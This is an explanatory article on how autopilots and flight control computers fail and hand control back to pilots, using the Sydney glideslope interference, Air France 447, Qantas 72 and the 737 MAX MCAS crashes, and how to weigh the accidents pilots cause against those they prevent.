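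After the 2025 incident, Tasman Cargo asked its crews to report interference. Between November and March they reported nine more suspected cases on the same runway. Each time, flight data showed a large aircraft at the holding point or moving from it onto the runway. Other airlines reported no cases between January 2025 and January 2026. Australian rules do not require anyone to report glideslope interference, so it seems more likely that their crews overlooked the problem or did not report it than that it affected only one cargo airline. As with the altimeters at Amsterdam, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs.

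Tasman Cargo now requires a go-around if the glideslope fails, and teaches crews when the beams are protected. Boeing plans new software for the 767 in 2027, though not as a direct response to this flight. In the attitude-holding mode, the software will limit the descent to 3.25 degrees, or about 1,100 feet per minute at 190 knots. If the aircraft is still in that mode after 15 seconds, a "no autoland" message will appear, and ten seconds later the autopilot will disconnect. With this software, the autopilot on the Sydney flight would have disconnected at around 3,500 feet instead of 1,850.

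### Phone masts and false satellite signals

Sources outside the airport can also interfere with landing equipment. Radio altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. In January 2022, American phone companies began 5G service just below that band, at 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz. The FAA feared that the phone signals would cause false altimeter readings or none. It prohibited automatic landings and some other low-visibility operations near 5G masts unless tests had shown that the aircraft's altimeters worked reliably there. Airlines then fitted filters or new altimeters, which the FAA required across American airline fleets from February 2024. The gap between phone and altimeter frequencies may shrink again, because the American government has since moved to open frequencies even closer to the altimeters' band.

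Interference with satellite navigation is more widespread, especially near war zones. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give the aircraft a wrong position. Neither distorts the beams of an instrument landing system, so an ordinary automatic landing can continue. The danger is greater for approaches that use satellite guidance and for terrain warnings, which depend on the aircraft's position.

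Spoofing could also weaken one of the ways crews check the landing beams. Boeing advises crews who suspect a false glideslope to check that their altitude is about 300 feet for each nautical mile from the runway, or to check their position on the navigation display. If that display relies on a spoofed position, it could mislead them too. A distance measured by radio from a ground station would still be reliable.

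### Were these pilot errors?

In all three cases, the pilots could have prevented the outcome by taking over sooner. Code7700's *case study sia 327*, written from a pilot's point of view, argues that crews must understand the limits of automation and supervise it "like you would a fledgling pilot". Code7700's *case study turkish airlines 1951* criticises the Amsterdam crew on the same grounds for letting the autopilot fly with idle thrust and the nose abnormally high. These standards are reasonable, and the 787 crew at Sydney met them.

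But they also show how much the design depends on the pilot. In the ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026), Stuart Macleod, the bureau's director of transport safety, said that automation still relies on crews being constantly aware of what it is doing. If so, the safety calculation should include an estimate of how reliably crews monitor the automation.

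Some risk calculations include an estimate of how often pilots will recognise a fault, and it is low. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which adapts aviation's method for cars, gives the figures used. In Category III the assumed chance is zero, so the system has to be safe enough without the pilot catching a false signal. In Category I it is 25%. The Munich crew were using a Category III autopilot under Category I protection. By the Category I estimate, three crews in four would not recognise a false signal, though pilots who can see the runway may do better.

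Boeing's judgement in 2004 required pilots to do much better than 25%. Such a judgement can go wrong, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a false height closes the throttles on one approach in 100,000, and pilots fail to recover one time in 1,000. The risk of a crash is then one in 100 million approaches, well within the usual limit of one in ten million. Now suppose that on half of all approaches the aircraft has to slow down and descend steeply, which hides the fault, and that pilots then fail one time in 50. The overall risk rises to about one in ten million, so this fault alone roughly reaches the limit. Assuming that half of approaches are steep is realistic for Amsterdam, where controllers turned more than half of that runway's arrivals onto the final approach close to the runway.

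A simulator test in which pilots expect trouble would not reveal this, because the chance of overlooking a fault depends on what else is happening. As with redundant autopilots, engineers can multiply the chance of a fault by the chance that the pilot misses it only if the two are independent.

"Pilot error" fits Sydney best, where the crew had a visible caution, a written procedure and more than a minute to act. It fits Munich less well. The pilots should have disconnected the autopilot, but they had only about six seconds between the first bank and touchdown, and the captain used a reasonable control just as it stopped working. At Amsterdam, three pilots missed a falling airspeed for 24 seconds. That was a serious lapse, but Boeing had known for five years that the fault could occur and had left it to crews to notice.

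Closer monitoring would not catch every fault. The ATSB also investigated a Saab 340 that descended below the glideslope at Sydney in October 2022, at night and in cloud, with the autopilot engaged. An instrument fault made the displays show the aircraft on the glideslope, with no failure warning. However closely pilots watched the glideslope indication, they could have found the error only by comparing their altitude with their distance from the runway.

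Better design can reduce reliance on the pilot. An autothrottle that compared both radio altimeters would probably have maintained engine power at Amsterdam, and Boeing's planned limit on the 767's descent will protect crews even when they are inattentive. But the new software will still disconnect the autopilot after 25 seconds, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in cloud moments after an unexpected failure.

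## Air France 447: the autopilot hands control back

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over without warning on 1 June 2009, at night and in cloud, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down, and French investigators then reconstructed the flight from its recorders.

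### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, and on long flights the autopilot does nearly all the flying.

An airliner works out its speed from the pressure of air entering forward-facing tubes called pitot probes, of which the A330 has three. As ice blocked them, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected that the measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control.

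The aircraft also lost its protection against stalling. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which normally limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to a mode called alternate law, in which this limit no longer applied and the pilot could stall the aircraft.

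| Seconds after disconnection | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 feet | The co-pilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 31 | About 37,000 feet | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots |
| 46 | About 37,500 feet | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the co-pilot selects full thrust but keeps raising the nose |
| About 60 | About 38,000 feet | The aircraft stops climbing, and all the speed displays agree at 185 knots |
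| 97 | About 35,000 feet | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops within seconds |
| About 130 | Below 31,500 feet | The co-pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 263 | Sea level | The recordings end, with the aircraft falling at 10,900 feet per minute |

The co-pilot needed to do little at first. A simulation showed that if he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with very little change in pitch or altitude. The procedure for unreliable airspeed called for five degrees of nose-up pitch and a set level of thrust. Instead, he raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

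Investigators thought surprise explained why the co-pilot at the controls first pulled back on the stick, but they could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in stopping the aircraft from rolling, or he may have feared it was flying too fast. The other co-pilot saw that they were climbing and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. The two sidesticks were not linked, so the other co-pilot could not easily see how his colleague was moving the stick.

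The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft had stalled. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped, although the wing was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response to a stall, made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the co-pilot then raised the nose and the warning stopped.

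The displays did not help the crew diagnose the problem either, and none of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. Several computers had detected the bad speed readings, but the messages listed only the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times, and it began to command a climb just before the continuous stall warning.

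### Thirteen flights that ended safely

Under the A330's certification, a total loss of airspeed information counted as a "major" failure, well short of catastrophic. That classification assumed that pilots would keep the aircraft under control, recognise the problem quickly and apply the procedure. The investigators examined 13 cases in which other A330 and A340 flights had lost reliable airspeed readings, to see whether those crews had done so.

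The autopilot disconnected every time, and all 13 crews kept control. Apart from some deliberate descents, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. But there was no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and crews tended to dismiss it as inconsistent with what they were seeing.

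Such flights had reassured Airbus, Air France and the regulators, because none had strayed dangerously far from its path. But most of the expected response had failed on those flights too. The crews came through because they moved the controls moderately and the airspeed readings returned within three minutes and 20 seconds. On flight 447, basic handling also failed, and the struggle to control the aircraft made it harder to work out what was wrong, so handling and diagnosis were not independent defences.

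The record was also much too short to justify the classification. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion. If the failure occurs as often as the rules allow, and mishandling it destroys the aircraft, pilots must mishandle fewer than one case in 10,000 to stay within the catastrophic limit. Thirteen successes rule out only a mishandling rate above about one in five.

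Air France had started to replace the probes, and had modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. EASA had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to require the change. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies said they would appeal.

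The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". If that means the pilots' actions made no difference, it is hard to reconcile with the flight recorder data. Thirteen other crews had experienced much the same failure without losing control. But the judge's point about the causal chain is sound, because the companies had relied on a response that crews were not giving.

### Whose failure was it?

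The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, because it had lost a measurement it needed. Staying engaged could have been worse, since an autopilot that follows a false speed may pitch the aircraft dangerously up or down. On seven of the other 13 flights, the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the incident, and on two of those the autopilot did use two false speeds that agreed with each other.

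The accident is therefore poor evidence either that autopilots fly badly or that they are reliable. If an autopilot disconnects whenever its sensors fail, its record will consist mostly of easy hours, and the hard minutes that follow will count against the pilots. A comparison of autopilots and pilots has to include what happens after a disconnection, because passengers bear the risk of the whole flight.

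Cruise autopilots can disconnect like this because pilots are supposed to have time to respond at high altitude. Flight 447 was seven miles up, but the continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The accident suggests that some failures in cruise call for a fail-operational system, as do failures in the last seconds of a landing in fog.

### Bainbridge's ironies

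Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the underlying difficulty 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, where automatic controls had taken over the routine work and operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers often automated tasks because they considered people unreliable, but they left operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators ended up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones.

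Two of those tasks are watching the automation and taking over from it. Taking over requires physical skills, which Bainbridge argued fade without use, especially the judgement of how far and how quickly to move a control. It also requires knowledge that people retain only by using it. Operators usually take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than average, but lack of practice has made them less skilled.

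An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected has no such time to prepare. On flight 447, the captain had the least chance to form a picture of what was happening. He returned to the cockpit a minute and a half after the trouble began, when the aircraft was already falling, and his two colleagues told him they had lost control and did not understand why.

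Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, as at Amsterdam, where the autopilot kept raising the nose while the speed fell. On Flight 447, by contrast, the pilots knew within a second or two that the autopilot had disconnected, so the accident is evidence about how pilots take over much more than about how well they monitor.

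Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training people. She also argued that training is not enough when a process can fail within seconds. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are habits.

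Loss of skill is a poor explanation for the co-pilots' difficulty in flying by hand at high altitude, because nobody had trained them to do it. They had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months before the accident, but at low altitude, in a known scenario, and without the many messages they met over the Atlantic. They had also practised stalls only at low altitude, where the margin before the stall warning is wider. More hand flying on ordinary departures and arrivals would have taught them little about handling an aircraft near its ceiling.

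### Sixteen airline pilots in a simulator

The best direct test of Bainbridge's claims about skill comes from NASA. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a go-around with different amounts of automation. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice and did not point out problems.

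Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet they had lost little of their manual flying skill. The researchers counted the altitude and speed assignments that pilots missed by more than 300 feet or 10 knots during the arrival.

| On the arrival | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned courses missed | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
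| Assigned speeds missed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Assigned altitudes missed | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Time spent thinking about something else | 20% | 12% | 7% |

The last row covers the whole session, not just the arrival. The differences in accuracy on the arrival were not statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily have missed a real difference. The go-around, where everything happens faster, was harder. Pilots flying by hand missed 14 of 64 speed assignments.

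They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Four did not set the course for the final approach, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading on the go-around.

In the test closest to flight 447, the researchers made every airspeed display in the cockpit show a false speed and secretly switched off the automatic failure warnings. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But 15 had followed the false speed until the controls shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which the Air France co-pilot did not do, but only five added thrust. Eight pilots set off the warning four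 or more times, one of them 13 times.

This is worse than the record of the 13 real flights, probably in part because of the set-up. The pilots had no failure warnings and no colleague who could speak up. The false speeds agreed with each other, so the pilots could not find the fault by comparing displays. But they were in a simulator for an experiment and had already faced other faults, so they had more reason to expect trouble than a crew cruising at two in the morning.

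Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also set off more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. With so few pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.9. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots' diagnostic skills decay when they are habitually inattentive while the automation flies. This is plausible, but the study measured mind-wandering and performance at the same time, and pilots who are less able or more tired might both lose focus more often and set off more warnings.

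The results support half of Bainbridge's argument about skill. Pilots get worse at diagnosing problems and keeping track of the flight, but their well-learned control of the aircraft lasts surprisingly well. The NASA researchers took as their starting point a 1971 experiment that had found the same pattern in newly trained pilots after four months without flying.

### More practice, or less reliance on pilots?

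The FAA commissioned a much larger review, based on flights in service, from a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and universities. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 2013) covered 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and observers' records from 9,155 ordinary flights. The group identified weaknesses in manual flying, including recovery from stalls and handling the aircraft just after automation disconnects. It also repeatedly raised concerns about declining knowledge and skill.

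The group also observed that skills pilots once used on every flight had become a fallback for when better equipment fails. But it warned against treating its error counts as rates for airline flying, because it had selected accidents and incidents that involved managing the flight path. The review can therefore show that poor handling contributes to accidents, but not how often pilots mishandle a takeover from the autopilot.

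One response is to have pilots fly by hand more often. Casner and colleagues recommended some extra practice without the flight director, though their results more strongly support practising navigation and diagnosis. They doubted that telling pilots to monitor more closely would help, since people find it hard to keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. Practising on passenger flights could also lead to more altitude errors. In the simulator, pilots strayed from their assigned altitudes more often by hand than with the autopilot, though the difference could be due to chance.

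*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly for relying on people, because training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them. It criticises designers for treating variation in what people do as a liability to eliminate. The 13 safe flights partly support this, since the crews coped without using the procedure written for the situation. But the same freedom to improvise led to the loss of flight 447, so the argument supports keeping pilots involved but does not show that they are a dependable backup.

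The alternative is to design the aircraft to rely less on the pilot. The French investigators asked regulators for better training in high-altitude flying and in handling surprise. They also asked for a dedicated message for unreliable airspeed, a review of the stall warning's cut-off at low speeds, and a flight director that does not command a climb during a stall. A more ambitious design would automatically hold a safe pitch and thrust while the airspeed readings are unreliable, leaving the pilots free to work out the cause.

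For a known failure such as iced probes, the case for changing the aircraft is stronger, because an automatic response is easier to test than the reaction of a surprised crew. Training matters more for failures that nobody has foreseen, for which Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies rather than a response to each fault. The NASA results give this advice some support. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instruments in airline training did no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

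Regulators have mostly chosen training. American rules that took full effect in March 2019 require airline pilots to practise in a simulator flying by hand with unreliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall. The training also covers slow flight, hand-flown instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from upsets, in which the aircraft has pitched or rolled far beyond normal. European rules also require airlines to train pilots to prevent and recover from upsets.

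None of this sets a minimum amount of hand flying on ordinary flights. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, took up the 2013 findings and proposed training, practice and checks in manual flying, monitoring and intervention. The FAA has since issued non-binding guidance encouraging airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand in service, so airlines still largely decide how much practice their pilots get outside the simulator.

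## When pilots must overrule the computers: Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Eight months before flight 447, another Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, lost its autopilot at cruising altitude because of bad data. The flight control computers stayed on, and while the captain was flying by hand towards Perth on 7 October 2008, they twice pushed the nose down in response to angle-of-attack readings that falsely indicated a stall. Ten years later, false readings caused a different system on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down too. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

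Like many autopilots, both systems moved the controls in response to sensor readings and left the pilot to cope if a reading was false. But neither was an autopilot. The A330's autopilot was off during both dives, and the Boeing system worked only when the autopilot was off. A computer may therefore still move the controls after a pilot switches off the autopilot, so an accident in manual flight is not always evidence about how well pilots fly.

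### How one false reading got past three sensors

An A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit. About three hours into the Qantas flight, one of the units began to mix brief false values, or spikes, with its correct readings. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Investigators never found what triggered the fault, and the unit worked normally after a restart.

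For most measurements, the flight control computers used the middle one of the three values, so a single wild reading had no effect. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors were. One was on the left of the fuselage and two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. Airbus therefore had the computers average the left sensor with one of the right-hand ones, and use the third only as a check. The ATSB describes how the computers filtered out bad readings:

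1. If either of the two averaged readings strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor, and without the usual limit on how fast the average could change.

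This handled a single spike or a lasting fault, but it failed if there were two short spikes and the second was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. Before the first dive, the faulty unit reported 50.6 degrees and the healthy one 2.3 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. Two separate protections against high angles of attack then added their commands together and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by 10 degrees. If the false average had been above 30 degrees, the computers would have switched off one of the protections and the dive would have been gentler.

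Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and different teams had written the software for each channel. Both teams worked from the same specification, so comparing the channels could catch a coding mistake but not a flaw in the specified method. Butler and Finelli's doubts about independent versions of a program apply here too.

Airbus had introduced the flaw while fixing a different problem it had found in flight tests before the A330 entered service. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations all missed the flaw. The ATSB thought engineers would probably have found it if they had systematically worked through every kind of input, especially when the filter changed modes. They had no particular reason to look for repeated spikes, because neither Airbus nor the maker of the air data units had ever seen any.

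### Two dives and a landing by hand

The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the spikes began, and the captain took over. He received warnings that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast, while the speed and altitude on his display fluctuated. He stopped relying on that display and flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments.

Two minutes later the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but for about 1.8 seconds this had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could bring it back up. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft dived again, more gently, and lost 400 feet. This time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The captain tried to overrule the computers both times, but he couldn't until their false reading had faded.

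The first dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The two channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, so each dive produced a mismatch between them. The computers' own fault detection caught it, and the computers involved lost control of the elevators. After the second dive, the system fell back to a mode with fewer protections. A third dive as steep as the first was then very unlikely, but the crew could not know that. They diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. The captain descended cautiously in wide turns, with the autopilot and automatic thrust off, while another pilot controlled the cabin pressure by hand. They landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

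It is hard to say whether the crew saved the aircraft. The ATSB called their response timely and appropriate, but thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a crash even in worse circumstances. Close to the ground, one of the protections was unavailable and the other acted only after a delay long enough to block such spikes. In simulations of a false dive just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The aircraft still had to land at Learmonth, and the second autopilot might have been able to fly at least part of the diversion. It had worked for the 15 seconds before the captain switched it off, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required.

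The ATSB classified the effect as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. The rules allow up to one such event in ten million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour. This was the only one in 28 million hours on the A330 and the similar A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour, which is within the limit. But with only one event, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.7 × 10^-7, so the record is consistent with the limit but doesn't show that the aircraft met it.

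### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to meet the last condition.

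Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A sensor stuck at a high value could therefore keep restarting MCAS indefinitely. To end the cycle, the crew had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to trim the aircraft by hand.

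| Flight | False reading | Nose-down commands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Spikes of about 50 degrees from one sensor of three | Two dives | Landed, at least 119 injured |
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Left sensor about 20 degrees above the right | Several, until the captain used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Left sensor about 20 degrees above the right | More than 20 | Crashed, killing all 189 |
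| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Left sensor about 59 degrees above the right | At least three | Crashed, killing all 157 |

The three 737 crews responded differently to much the same fault. On the first Lion Air flight, the captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned almost at once. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. The next day's crew did not use the switches. They countered repeated nose-down movements for about six minutes but did not fully cancel the last few.

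The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows two short nose-up movements of the electric trim, so the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down once more. Four months earlier, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure in which pilots were to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Using the right switches was evidently not enough once the aircraft was badly out of trim.

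Redundancy explains only part of the difference between the two designs. The A330 compared three sensors and still acted on a false reading, though it would almost certainly have rejected a sensor that stayed 20 degrees too high. Its false commands lasted only a few seconds. After two dives, its computers switched off one of the two protections that had caused the dives, which limited how steep another could be. MCAS could repeat its command for as long as the sensor was wrong, and the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had moved it until somebody moved it back.

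### The pilot that Boeing assumed

Boeing had classified the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two steps below catastrophic. This classification assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they had memorised.

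Boeing tested the classification with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault behind it. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air captain who landed safely said his crew had worked through three checklists, only one of which dealt with the stabiliser. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

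Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly but did not clearly explain how to allow for multiple alerts. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most.

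The accident record makes the assumption look even weaker. The MCAS failure was rated "major", like the airspeed failure on Air France 447, so by the same reasoning crews must mishandle fewer than one in 10,000 such failures. In the three known cases on the 737 MAX, two crews lost the aircraft. Other crews may have coped with the same fault without it being reported, but two losses would fit the assumed rate only if there had been about 20,000 cases.

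### "Pilot error" in 80% of accidents

Accident statistics can make the pilots in such cases look like the main problem. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) of NASA note in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to argue for reducing or eliminating the human role. For example, the aviation news service The Air Current reports that Wisk, an air taxi developer backed by Boeing, argued that autonomous aircraft would help eliminate human error. Wisk contrasted the 80% figure with the early days of flight, when mechanical failures caused 80% of accidents.

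But the percentage of accidents caused by pilot error can rise without pilots getting any worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 accidents in ten years, 80 from mechanical failures and 20 from pilot error. Engineers then prevent 75 of the mechanical ones, so the next ten years have 25 accidents, 20 of them still from pilot error. Pilot error's share has risen from 20% to 80% because the machines improved.

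"Implicated" is also a weak word. An analyst who looks for any contributing error could count both 737 MAX crashes as pilot error, because neither crew carried out the expected procedure in full. Yet removing the pilots and changing nothing else would have left nobody to counter MCAS. The American road safety agency used to publish a similar figure, that driver error causes 94% of serious car crashes, but removed it from its website in 2022, partly because the NTSB's next chair, Jennifer Homendy, objected to it.

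The biggest flaw is that accident data leave out the accidents pilots prevent. If the Lion Air aircraft had not crashed on its next flight, the only record of the previous crew's success would probably have been a maintenance entry about faulty instruments.

### How often do pilots prevent an accident?

In the 2013 review by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, observers' records indicated that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. The main difficulty with this figure is that it does not distinguish minor faults with a standard remedy from failures that would bring the aircraft down. Chance is a lesser concern because the number of flights was large.

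The Air Current reports that Holbrook used this figure to calculate that pilots step in to manage a malfunction more than 157,000 times for every accident that involves pilot error and kills someone or destroys the aircraft. If 157,000 flights with a malfunction are 20% of all flights, this ratio implies about one such accident per 785,000 flights.

How favourable this is to pilots depends on how many of the malfunctions would have caused an accident if nobody had acted:

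| Share of managed malfunctions that would otherwise cause an accident | Accidents prevented for each one pilots contribute to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 16 |
| 1 in 50,000 | About 3 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 0.16 |

Nobody appears to have measured this share. Holbrook concluded that people "contribute to safety far more than they reduce safety". That may well be right, since even one serious case in 10,000 would be enough. But the ratio of 157,000 to one doesn't establish it, because it compares interventions with accidents, and most interventions probably don't prevent an accident.

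NASA researchers and others have been looking for better evidence. Proceedings from ISAP (2021), an aviation psychology symposium, include a study of how pilots and other staff described their own safety-producing behaviour in their incident reports. Another paper compared ways of learning from observers' records of flights. These reports and records can show how crews keep a flight safe. They are less useful for counting rescues, because people choose what to report and a pilot who dealt with a problem early can't know how it would have ended.

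*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA article in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, holds that airline pilots spend the vast majority of their time taking actions that make a flight safer. The union has an interest in that conclusion, but *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, 2023), a study published by the FAA, also finds that pilots still play a vital role in reducing risk.

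### What a replacement would have to do

An example shows why the accidents pilots prevent must be counted along with those they cause. Suppose that in every 10 million flights pilots cause 7 accidents and prevent 20 others, and that 3 more happen that pilots could neither cause nor prevent. Accident records would show 10 accidents, 70% of them due to pilot error. Someone who saw only those records might expect aircraft without pilots to have 3 accidents in the same number of flights, because the records leave out the 20 that pilots prevented.

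| Who flies | Accidents the pilots or machine cause | Dangerous situations nobody resolves | Other accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| A machine that makes no mistakes but prevents none of the 20 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| A machine that makes no mistakes and prevents 14 of the 20 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| A machine that causes 2 accidents and prevents 14 of the 20 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 |

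The machine in the second row removes every pilot error and still more than doubles the number of accidents. In general, if pilots cause *E* accidents and prevent *S*, and a machine causes *m* and prevents a share *r* of the accidents that pilots used to prevent, the machine is safer when:

*m* + (1 − *r*)*S* < *E*

With these numbers, a machine that never makes a mistake must prevent more than 65% of the accidents that pilots used to prevent. If it causes two accidents of its own, it must prevent more than 75%.

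Supporters of automation can reply that many of these rescues are routine, and that a better machine could do them or make them unnecessary. NASA's own work partly supports this. *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II* contrasts a few celebrated "heroic saves" with the many more occasions when crews contribute through everyday work. Some of that work is following a fixed list. After the first dive on Qantas 72, for example, the crew followed a message instructing them to switch a flight control computer off and on, a step that software could perform.

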